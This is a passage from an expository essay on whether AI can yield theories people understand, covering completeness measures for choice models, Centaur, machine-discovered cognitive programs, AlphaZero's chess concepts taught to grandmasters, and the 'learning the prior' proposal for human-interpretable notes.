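Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a domain has a short theory. If her method finds 90 per cent of the hidden laws in comparable artificial worlds, a failure to find one in the real domain should lower her estimate to about 9 per cent. If the method finds only 20 per cent, her estimate should fall only to about 44 per cent. These figures assume that the artificial laws are as hard to find as the real one, which is difficult to ensure because a real theory may need a concept that the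 designers of the artificial worlds never thought to include.

The way accuracy changes with a model's length is another clue to whether a domain has a short theory. A short theory is likely if a few variables account for most of the data, as with Kepler's third law. If accuracy improves only gradually as a model grows from ten terms to ten million, the domain may consist of many small facts. But a poor choice of variables can produce the same gradual improvement, so researchers would have to try several sets of variables before drawing that conclusion.

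### From laws back to predictions

In July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues argued that AI for physics is going through the historical stages of physics in reverse, from formulas back to predicting patterns. Early AI systems such as BACON and Eureqa produced formulas, while the most prominent recent ones, such as AlphaFold and the weather model GraphCast, make predictions without producing formulas. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this change to the success of large networks with plenty of data, which often beat methods designed around human theories and so give developers good reason to build predictors. They found no case in which an AI system has successfully introduced a new principle or mathematical framework.

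Shalyt and colleagues say they are describing a shift in the most visible work, not a universal law or a strict timeline, and acknowledge that many researchers still look for formulas. The cloud equation and the gluon formula are recent examples. AlphaFold is an awkward example of a retreat from laws, because biologists never had a formula that gave a protein's shape from its sequence. The trend may reflect which problems researchers now choose as much as how they solve them.

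### Whether useful predictions need understanding

Some scientists are not troubled by the trend. In *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026), the theoretical physicist David Sutherland said that reproducibility matters more to him than interpretability. Another physicist, Admir Greljo, argued that people could check an autonomous system's results by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. The Transmitter argues that the public would accept predictions without explanations. It points out that the main US agencies for health and science research spend about 250 times as much as the national arts agency, which suggests that the public is not paying for the pleasure scientists take in understanding. Shalyt and colleagues themselves consider the possibility that AI systems will develop mathematics they can't explain to people, in which case insisting on explanations might slow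 progress.

AlphaFold is good evidence that predictions can be useful without a theory. Experimenters can use a predicted structure without knowing how the network produced it, and predictions have sometimes helped them correct errors in their own structures. When predictions are easy to test and new cases resemble old ones, a theory may add little.

Shalyt and colleagues reply that a black box gives scientists nothing specific to prove wrong. When it fails, engineers can retrain it, but the failure doesn't reveal a mistaken assumption the way Mercury's orbit eventually did for Newton's law. They add that major advances in physics have often begun where data were scarce, which is where large networks have the least advantage.

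The binding tests show a more practical problem with relying on reproducibility. Several models predicted that ATP would stay in a pocket that could no longer hold it, so comparing them would only have made the wrong answer look more reliable. Masters and colleagues found the error because they knew that bulky side chains take up space and that opposite charges attract, so they could work out which changes should drive ATP away.

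## Compact models of human and animal choice

People offered the same gamble often choose differently, so a theory of choice can't be expected to be as exact as Newton's law. If a theory predicts 84 per cent of choices correctly, a psychologist needs to know whether the remaining 16 per cent reflects noise or something the theory has missed. A black-box predictor can help here, even if nobody learns anything from its workings, because its accuracy shows roughly how much of people's choice behaviour is predictable.

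### The completeness of a theory

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, turned this comparison into a number. The completeness of a theory is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive guess that the theory captures:

completeness = (E_naive − E_theory)/(E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average error on new data. E_naive is the error of a crude rule, and E_best is the lowest error any rule could reach from the same inputs.

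In one example, 179 students in Zurich considered 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and stated the smallest sure payment they would prefer to each lottery. The naive rule, which predicts that people will name the lottery's average payout, had an average squared error of 103.81. To estimate E_best, the researchers used a lookup table that predicts the average answer other people gave to the same lottery. The table still had an error of 65.58 because students gave different answers to the same lottery.

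The theory under test was a version of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. It assumes that people distort both the payoffs and the probabilities. A probability p gets the weight

w(p) = δpᵞ/(δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

With the fitted constants (δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.525), a 5 per cent chance counts as about 10 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance as about 70. A reader can see from this, without calculating anything, why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance. The theory's error was 67.38, so its completeness was

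(103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43/38.23 ≈ 95 per cent

Expected utility theory, which distorts only the payoffs, scored 11 per cent. Prospect theory has four constants here and the lookup table has 50 entries, so prospect theory also has a much shorter description length. Unlike the table, it can also predict answers to a new lottery.

Completeness can correct a misleading impression from raw accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a model of how people play unfamiliar games. In practice, the model always predicted the move with the highest average payoff against an opponent who picks at random. It was wrong 49 per cent of the time on one set of games and 44 per cent on another, but its completeness was about two thirds on both, because play in the first set was harder to predict. On games where that move was much better than the alternatives, completeness rose to 97 per cent. A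 theory's score therefore depends on which experiments the researchers include. When people tried to make up random coin flips, the best theory tested captured only 24 per cent of the predictable pattern.

A theory can also score well because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything, and Fudenberg and colleagues left open whether that explains prospect theory's 95 per cent. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which researchers measure by fitting a theory to made-up data, as *Theory as data compression* (2026) explains. A theory that fits real answers well and made-up ones badly has captured something about people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes a trade-off between the two measures, with machine-learning programs generally scoring high on completeness. *Comparing the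 Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) changes the completeness score to consider more than a theory's best-fitting constants, so a theory scores lower if many other values of those constants would predict badly.

### Ten thousand pairs of gambles

A lookup table can estimate the best achievable accuracy only when many people have faced exactly the same problem. For new problems, a neural network can provide the estimate instead. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier data set. They fitted their models to about 9,000 of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

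Theories of how people choose between gambles can be ordered from the most restricted to the least. Suppose gamble A offers an 80 per cent chance of $10 and gamble B offers $7 for certain. The simplest theory values a gamble at its average payout, Σxᵢpᵢ, where xᵢ is a payoff and pᵢ its probability. A is worth $8 and B $7, so the theory predicts that people will choose A. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with a subjective value u(xᵢ). If u is the square root, A is worth 0.8 × 3.16 = 2.53 and B is worth 2.65, so the theory predicts that people will choose B. Prospect theory also replaces the probabilities with subjective weights.

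Economists have usually chosen a formula for u and adjusted its constants. Peterson and colleagues instead had a small neural network learn the whole curve, and left the rest of the theory unchanged. This meant they didn't have to guess the shape of u to test the assumption that people add up subjective values. The learned curve predicted choices better than any of the curves economists had proposed, though it resembled them: each extra dollar was worth less than the last, and losses were treated differently from gains.

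The next class of models removed the rule that payoffs and probabilities combine by multiplying and adding, but still valued each gamble separately. Under such a theory, a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The last class also dropped the requirement of separate values and used a network that takes both gambles as input together. The accuracies below are the share of problems on which a model correctly predicted the gamble most people chose.

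| Model | What the network may learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A curve for payoffs | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Curves for payoffs and probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, and when to use them | 84.15% |

The largest improvement came when the models could compare the two gambles. This is evidence that the value people give a gamble depends on the alternative, but the network did not show how. The researchers therefore looked at problems where the classic theories did worse than the network. These included pairs in which every outcome of one gamble beats every outcome of the other, such as "$10 or $11" against "$8 or $9". Most people can see at a glance which is better. But in a theory that values each gamble separately, the two differ by only about $2, as two risky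 gambles that are hard to compare might.

Their readable model, the mixture of theories, gives a fixed probability of choosing the worse gamble in such pairs. For all other pairs, it blends two payoff curves and two probability curves. One payoff curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small chances. These curves resemble those of expected utility theory and prospect theory, so economists can apply decades of mathematical results to them.

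The mixture's accuracy is only 0.66 percentage points below the unconstrained network's, and its squared error is slightly lower. But two neural networks still set the blend of curves for each pair of gambles, so the mixture's 84.15 per cent accuracy depends partly on them. Peterson and colleagues found that the largest and smallest payoffs and the spread between outcomes were the best predictors of which payoff curve the model used. This suggests when people become more averse to losses, but it doesn't give a rule that a reader could apply by hand. Replacing the networks with such a rule would presumably reduce accuracy further.

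On data sets the size of those in earlier experiments, theories devised by people tended to beat machine-learned ones, but the order reversed as the data grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because data were scarce, and that they will have to become more complex. Their results support this for prediction, but don't settle whether people could still reason with the more complex theories.

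### Centaur

Peterson and colleagues studied one kind of decision. In *Centaur* (2024 preprint; revised version in *Nature*, 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues aimed to predict behaviour in almost any psychology experiment that one can describe in words. They assembled a data set, Psych-101, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and wrote each session out as text. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict what each person did next.

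One test of whether Centaur could handle something new changed the story around the two-stage task, which was in its training data. In the original version, a person chooses between two spaceships. Each usually flies to one planet but sometimes to the other, and the chance of finding treasure on each planet changes over time. The new version, which was not in the training data, replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Each model was scored by the average of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. On the magic-carpet version, Centaur scored 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a cognitive model designed for the task and 0.63 for Llama before fine-tuning. A score of 0.51 corresponds to a typical P of 60 per cent, and 0.61 to 54 per cent.

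This is an improvement, but the new story described the same task. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur also predicted people's behavior better than Llama did on a task with an extra option and on logic problems from outside its training data.

#### Using Centaur to repair a rule

In a case study, researchers used Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. The data came from an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formal model did not. In many of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers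 then revised the formal model to weigh the count and the best expert's opinion together. The revised version fitted the data about as well as Centaur did.

Centaur helped separate mistakes worth studying from noise. A choice that neither model predicts may be unpredictable, but if Centaur predicts a choice that the rule misses, the rule has probably left something out. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) had already used machine learning this way to improve a readable model of moral judgements step by step. People still had to notice what the missed choices had in common. This was fairly easy in the Centaur example because psychologists already knew that people use both strategies, counting and following the best cue.

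#### Whether Centaur explains anything

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to the underlying inference that, because Centaur reproduces people's behaviour, it works the way the mind does. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is, according to its full title, about "the limits of prediction as explanation in cognitive science".

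Other researchers removed information from Centaur's input that a person would need to do the tasks sensibly. Centaur still generally predicted choices better than the specialised cognitive models, so it was probably relying partly on patterns in the choices themselves, such as a tendency to repeat the previous one.

The critics have the better case about theory. By the standards of de Regt and Dieks, a model with 70 billion weights explains nothing until someone can say what follows from it. But psychologists can still use Centaur as Fudenberg and colleagues used the lookup table. A habit of repeating choices is also a fact about people, and a good theory of behaviour in the task should include it.

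### Programs written by a language model

In the product experiment, the researchers revised the rule themselves. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, automated the revisions. Their data came from people, rats and fruit flies that repeatedly chose between options and learned from the rewards. (Deep Paper, a website that summarises research, gives the numbers as 862 people, 20 rats and 347 flies.)

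The usual model of such learning is a short program. It keeps a value Q for each option and, after each choice, updates the value of the chosen one:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward and α is the learning rate. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.2 and r is 1, Q rises to 0.6. The program then chooses options with higher values more often. Researchers have added many refinements by hand, such as forgetting.

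Castro and colleagues used FunSearch, a tool that combines a language model with evolutionary search. The loop works roughly like this:

1. The language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
2. The system adjusts the new program's constants, such as its learning rate, to fit the recorded choices.
3. It scores the program on how well it predicts choices.
4. Programs with good scores go back into the pool for the language model to build on.

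This resembles PySR's search, but with changes proposed by a language model in place of random mutations. Because the language model was trained on a great deal of psychology and code, its changes are more likely to make sense, but they are also likely to resemble what researchers have already tried.

For all three species, the resulting programs predicted choices better than the best hand-made models. However, an earlier abstract, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), reports that an unconstrained neural network predicted rats' choices significantly better than either the classic models or the discovered programs. The conference version acknowledges that some programs are hard to parse, while others yield insights.

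That is not surprising, because the team chose its final programs mostly for accuracy, as Castro wrote in a thread about *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal* (2025). Castro added that other researchers could pick simpler programs from the trade-off curve. DataDIVER, the system in the May 2026 preprint *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, makes simplicity part of the search by looking for short programs that also fit well. Some of the programs' new predictions held up when the researchers checked them against existing data, which is better evidence than a good fit alone.

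Another option is to search for equations, as LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) did for people's reward learning in *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*. They concluded that this learning is nonlinear, whereas the update above changes Q in proportion to the surprise r − Q.

Different programs can make similarly good predictions. In *auto-psych* (2026), where AI agents also ran the experiments, three separate searches each found a model that outperformed those from the literature. The three models looked different but made similar predictions.

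### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, kept the neural network but made it small enough to study. A recurrent network carries a few numbers, one per unit, from each trial to the next and updates them according to what happened. The value Q in the standard model works the same way, but a researcher writes its update rule in advance, whereas the network learns its rule from the choices of one animal or person.

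The researchers compared these networks with more than 30 classic models on tasks performed by monkeys, rats and mice. In every task, a network with a given number of units predicted choices better than all classic models with the same number of changing variables. Two units were enough for the simpler tasks and four for the hardest, and larger networks did no better. However, even a network with one or two units takes longer to describe than a classic model, because it has 40 to 80 adjustable constants rather than 2 to 10.

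Fitting the extra constants also takes data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 trials from one subject to beat the classic models, but people in such experiments usually complete only 150 to 200. For people, the team therefore trained a large network on everyone's choices and then trained a small network per person to imitate the large one. The small networks again beat classic models of the same size, but the best fit required 5 to 20 units.

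#### Reading a network from a graph

With one unit and two options, a single number describes the animal's preference:

L = log(P(A₁)/P(A₂))

L is 0 when the animal is indifferent, and at L = 2 it chooses A₁ about 88 per cent of the time. The researchers plotted the change in L after each trial against L itself, with a separate line for each combination of choice and reward. This graph shows everything the network does. In the standard model, a reward from an option the animal had disliked causes a large change, because the reward is unexpected. In a model that uses Bayes's rule to infer which option is currently better, the same reward causes a small change, because the animal was already confident. The graph for one monkey looked more like the standard model's, but some of its lines were curved, so the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference was.

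A two-unit network showed a pattern that the classic models lacked. When a monkey chose an option and got no reward, the option's value drifted towards the value of the other option instead of towards zero. Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.3 and the first option stops giving rewards. If its value drifts towards zero, it will eventually fall below 0.3 and the monkey will come to prefer the other option. If it drifts towards 0.3, the monkey will only become indifferent between the two. Adding this drift to the standard model made it predict almost as well as the two-unit network. A person can state the amended model in a sentence and work out its predictions.

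The team also found that in rats and mice, a reward reached by an unusual route could leave the animal indifferent instead of strengthening a preference. In one task, animals that showed more of this effect performed better (correlation 0.62), so the effect was probably not an artifact of model fitting.

### What readability cost

The studies use different measures, so their results cannot go on a single scale.

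| Study | Readable model | More flexible model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and colleagues | Prospect theory with 4 constants | Lookup table with 50 entries | 95% of the achievable gain |
| Peterson and colleagues | Mixture of theories | Unconstrained network | 84.15% against 84.81% |
| Binz and colleagues | Repaired rule for product ratings | Centaur | About equal |
| Castro and colleagues, rats | Discovered programs | Unconstrained network | Network significantly better |
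| Ji-An and colleagues, animals | Networks with 2 or 4 units | Larger networks | No significant difference |
| Ji-An and colleagues, people | Networks with 2 to 4 units | Networks with 5 to 20 units | Larger networks fitted best |

The readable models mostly lost little accuracy compared with the more flexible ones, though the experiments made that likely. People and animals chose among a few options, and researchers recorded a few facts about each trial. Ji-An and colleagues point out that simple tasks should produce behaviour that can be described with few variables. The flexible models' accuracy is also only the best reached so far, so the measured loss for every readable model would grow if a better predictor were found.

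The studies report accuracy to a fraction of a per cent but give no comparable measurement of readability. Peterson and colleagues call their mixture interpretable because its curves resemble familiar ones. Ji-An and colleagues interpret their own graphs, Castro and colleagues analyse their own programs, and the DataDIVER preprint describes its programs as "readily understandable by human scientists". These judgements come from specialists who had spent months with the models, and none of the papers reports the test on other people that Michie's highest grade requires. The models might not pass such a test, since in Ai and colleagues' circuit experiment, explanations that had earned high grades gave learners no advantage over examples alone.

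## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that the chess program AlphaZero had developed and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. Although they studied chess rather than science, they tested the ideas on other people, whereas the psychologists who built readable models of choice judged for themselves whether the models were readable. PNAS published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

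The experiment can show whether experts can learn something that a network learned on its own and that they did not already know, as people would have to do with a new scientific theory. Chess makes this learning easy to score, because programs far stronger than any person can supply the answers. But a chess concept is closer to advice about which plans to prefer in certain positions than to a scientific theory. The rules of chess are already known exactly, so there is no hidden law to find and no body of data for a theory to compress. The experiment therefore can't show that a network has learned a compact theory, or that people could write one down.

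### A concept as a direction

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses the network to explore possible lines of play.

For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v, and measure how strongly the concept is present by the sum

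v·z = Σ vᵢzᵢ

Geometrically, v is a direction, and the sum measures how far the network's activity extends along it. A linear probe uses the same kind of sum but needs labelled examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) had used probes to show that many human chess concepts can be read from the network, although it was trained without human games. Finding a concept that people have no name for requires a method that doesn't need labels.

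AlphaZero's search supplied one. For any position, it records the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it explored and rejected. If there is a reason behind the preferred plan, some concept should be more strongly present along that line than along the others. Schut and colleagues therefore look for the v that makes Σ|vᵢ| as small as possible while meeting the condition

v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every move t

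where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. Keeping Σ|vᵢ| small sets most entries of v to zero. (A v made entirely of zeros would also meet the condition as written, so the method needs some minimum gap between the two sides as well.)

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (4, 7, 2) after a move in the preferred line and (5, 3, 2) after the matching move in a rejected line. The direction (0, 1, 0) is a candidate concept because its value is higher for the preferred line (7) than for the rejected one (3). The direction (1, 0, 0) is not a candidate because its value is lower for the preferred line (4) than for the rejected one (5).

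The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also add rejected lines that branch off a few moves later, and they ignore pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since AlphaZero's choice between those may be arbitrary. Many directions would still fit the conditions from one position, because the two layers they searched have 16,384 numbers each, far more than those conditions can determine. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of their vectors apply to a single position and that others represent concepts people already know.

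### Filtering the concepts

To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training, the researchers started from positions where two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger should score about 61 per cent against the weaker. For each concept, the researchers then collected puzzles, which are other positions where the same concept vector v separates the preferred line from a rejected one.

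The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each candidate concept from its puzzles. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version on fewer than 20 per cent of the puzzles. They trained it to match the full version's move probabilities on some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they present, the concept puzzles worked much better. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, the student did as well on new ones as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of playing against itself. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

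Students trained on concept puzzles also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. They evidently learned something more general than a single concept, perhaps because the puzzles came from harder positions.

The researchers then checked for novelty by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. They fed positions from both into the network and found the main directions in which its activity varied. One of the two layers had 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions from each set, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

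The novelty filter provides weaker evidence than the learning test. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect those games to fit them better than human games do. A grandmaster might also know an idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

### Four grandmasters

The four players included current and former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each stage usually had four puzzles per concept. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

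| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 25 to 47 per cent correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and got worse on 2.

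The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other figures. The 13 results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles, and with an average of 0.85 their standard error must be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than luck would usually produce, but by a much smaller margin, and all the results come from only four people.

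The study also had no human control group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply expect the answer to be a strange-looking move and search for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level always search for unobvious moves. That is reasonable, but a second group who studied AlphaZero's lines in random positions would have settled the question. The researchers made that comparison with the student networks but not with the players, probably because so few people play at this level. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

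### Concepts without words

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero instead moves it two squares further, where a black pawn can advance to attack it, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. White can now give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by the usual values (9 points for 6), and continue developing pieces. White then stands better, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square.

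Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move and leads to White sacrificing a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas and described part of the plan as "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues summarise the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to serve long-term and defensive aims, a description that would fit much strong chess. They tried to be more specific by linking it to concepts that already have labels, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. But they grant that it isn't clear what the two positions have in common, and their method produces no written description. A grandmaster who has learned the concept could probably teach it to a colleague only by showing more puzzles. This is a serious limit for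 science, where people have to state a theory before others can criticise it.

Schut and colleagues suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. One of them, Been Kim, developed this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They argue that people and machines divide up the world differently, so neither side's existing words will fit the other's concepts. They propose coining words that are general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

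The researchers demonstrated the idea on a language model, which stores a list of numbers for every word. They added an invented word and adjusted only its numbers, leaving the model's other weights fixed, until including the word in a request had the desired effect. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe such words in ordinary English, then checked each description by using it in place of the word. Some descriptions changed the models' behaviour as intended even though a person would see no connection between them and the concept, so a description that works for a model can be useless to people.

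These experiments taught machines words, mostly for concepts that people already had. They did not test whether a person can learn a machine's concept through a new word, as the chess players would have needed to do. A word would make a concept easier to refer to, but someone would still have to explain the concept. AI-Newton's codes for velocity and energy were new words, and physicists could read them only because they recognised the definitions.

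### When written rules help and when they hurt

The chemistry experiment by Muggleton and colleagues instead gave people a machine's result as four short written rules. Students who had failed to find the hidden relation from examples did much better after reading the rules. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some relations are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once someone states them. If any of AlphaZero's concepts are like that, the grandmasters might have learned more from a one-sentence explanation than from a dozen puzzles, but nobody had put the concepts into words.

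Rules can be hard for people to understand even when a program states them explicitly. Early programs learned to classify chess endgames and expressed the results as decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. According to Ai, chess experts had trouble understanding the trees because they were so complicated.

In Ai's own experiments, machine-learned rules sometimes made people worse at a game. One game was a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players took turns to claim nine territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A learning program had found rules for winning from a given position. To win in two moves, for example, a player should make a move that creates two "pairs" (lines with two of the player's marks and an empty third place) and leaves the opponent with none. People answered 15 questions, studied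 nine examples with or without the program's explanations, and then answered 15 more questions.

Ai proposes two conditions for an explanation to help. One concerns learning. If a program consists of n rules, each built from one of m templates with up to j conditions and a choice of p predicates (the basic terms of the rules), the number of possible programs is

mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

With four templates, two conditions and only three predicates, there are 108 possible rules. The program for winning in two moves has two rules, which allows about 12,000 possible programs. Winning in three moves takes a program of five rules, and there are about 15 billion of those. Ai conjectures that an explanation does harm when a learner has too many possible programs to search.

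The other condition is that applying the explanation's rules must take less mental work than solving the problem from the rules of the game alone, or the explanation brings no benefit. Counting pairs meets this condition because the player doesn't have to imagine every possible reply.

The results supported both conditions: harm appeared when there was too much to search through and no such shortcut. But the limit on search differs between groups of people, so researchers still have to find it by trial. Schut and colleagues recruited grandmasters because a grandmaster can presumably take in a far more complicated chess idea than a beginner can.

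An assistant can also help people with a task without reliably teaching them. Buçinca and colleagues designed an AI assistant to help people make better decisions and learn more from making them. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) reports that the gains in learning were less consistent than the gains in decision-making.

### Whether the teacher has to understand

Krenn and colleagues propose two conditions, either of which would be enough to show that an AI system itself has gained scientific understanding. The system meets the first if it satisfies de Regt and Dieks's criterion and can use what it recognises in a new context. It meets the second if it can teach a human expert to understand the same thing. They argue that scientists already judge one another this way, since nobody can observe another person's understanding directly.

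One proposed test is modelled on Turing's. A human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, and the teacher passes if the referee can't tell whose explanations are better.

One objection is that an expert can gain understanding from something that has none, as Kepler did from Tycho's tables. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) similarly argues that, because the beliefs of people and AI systems may differ, a system might not need scientific understanding to bring new understanding to people.

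Krenn and colleagues could reply that the tables had no understanding to transfer, and that a referee would get no answers from them. But requiring answers makes the test depend on the ability to converse. AlphaZero would fail it because it can't answer questions about its moves, yet the grandmasters seem to have learned from it. The researchers did most of the teaching, by extracting the vectors, discarding nearly all of them and choosing the puzzles.

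If the goal is theories that people can use, it matters more whether the student has learned than whether the teacher understands. King argues that teaching people in Michie's sense should be a central objective for AI scientists, and adds that different human scientists may need different explanations.

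## A proposed training objective: find notes that people can predict with

Google DeepMind trained AlphaZero to win at chess, and researchers looked for ideas that people could learn from it only afterwards. In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a training objective that depends on people. A program would search for notes, perhaps a few pages of rules and background facts, that people find plausible and that help them predict the data. He called this "learning the prior". Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

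Their main concern was safety rather than science. They wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems that know more about the world than people do, which requires access to what the systems have learned. But notes that people find plausible and can use to make predictions would also come close to being an intelligible theory.

### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, a program learns to name dog breeds from labelled photos in which all the huskies happen to be standing on snow. The program could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that a photo with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky. Both rules fit the photos, so prediction error on these photos cannot separate them, but the second rule fails when a husky is standing on grass.

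Anyone who knows huskies would spot that mistake. The proposal is for cases where people don't know the answers and there is too much data for them to study. Even people who have never heard of huskies know that the name of a breed describes the dog and not the ground under it. This kind of background knowledge is part of their prior, which is how probable they find a hypothesis before they see the data. The proposal uses it by choosing the notes z that maximise

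log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y|x, z)

P_H(z) is the probability that a person assigns to the notes before seeing the data. P_H(y|x, z) is the probability that a person who accepts the notes assigns to the correct label y for photo x. The sum runs over all the labelled photos.

People could not make all these judgements themselves, so networks learn to imitate them:

1. People compare pairs of candidate notes and say which is more plausible. One network learns to predict these judgements.
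2. People look at a photo and a set of notes and judge how likely a label is if the notes are true. A second network learns to predict those judgements.
3. A search program uses both networks to look for the notes with the highest total. As the search reaches new kinds of notes, people judge some of them too, and the networks train again on the new judgements.
4. People use the best notes to label a sample of the new photos. A third network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

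No one has to study the whole data set, because each judgement involves one photo or one pair of notes. The third network is still a black box, but it trains on a random sample of the photos it will have to label. People have already used the notes to generalise from huskies on snow to huskies on grass, so the network doesn't have to. It can still fail on cases too rare to appear in the sample.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the objective ranks notes. Suppose there are 100 photos, 50 of huskies on snow and 50 of greyhounds on grass, and the people know neither breed. The table lists each probability p as log₂(1/p) bits, so the best notes have the lowest total.

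| Notes | Bits for the notes | Bits for the 100 labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| "Huskies are fluffy and look like wolves" | 10 | 7.4 | 17.4 |
| "Huskies are the photos with white at the bottom" | 20 | 1.4 | 21.4 |
| A list of the label for every photo | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Without notes, people can only guess, so their error is one bit per photo. With the rule about the dog, they give the correct label a probability of 95 per cent. With the rule about snow, they give it 99 per cent, because white ground is easier to recognise than a resemblance to a wolf. Training on error alone would favour the rule about snow. The proposed objective favours the rule about the dog here because people find it about a thousand times more plausible, which gives it a 10-bit advantage.

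But that advantage is fixed, while the errors add up with every photo. With about 170 photos of the same kind, the rule about snow would overtake the rule about the dog. A single photo of a husky on grass would add about 6.6 bits to the snow rule's error and put it behind again, so the objective still needs varied data.

This arithmetic also lets a true theory succeed even if it seems strange at first. Huygens found universal attraction hard to accept. If someone like him gave a theory odds of one in a million, that would add 20 bits to its length. A theory that saved 12 bits on each additional moon, as Kepler's third law did in the earlier count, would recover those 20 bits after two moons.

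### A person as the decoder

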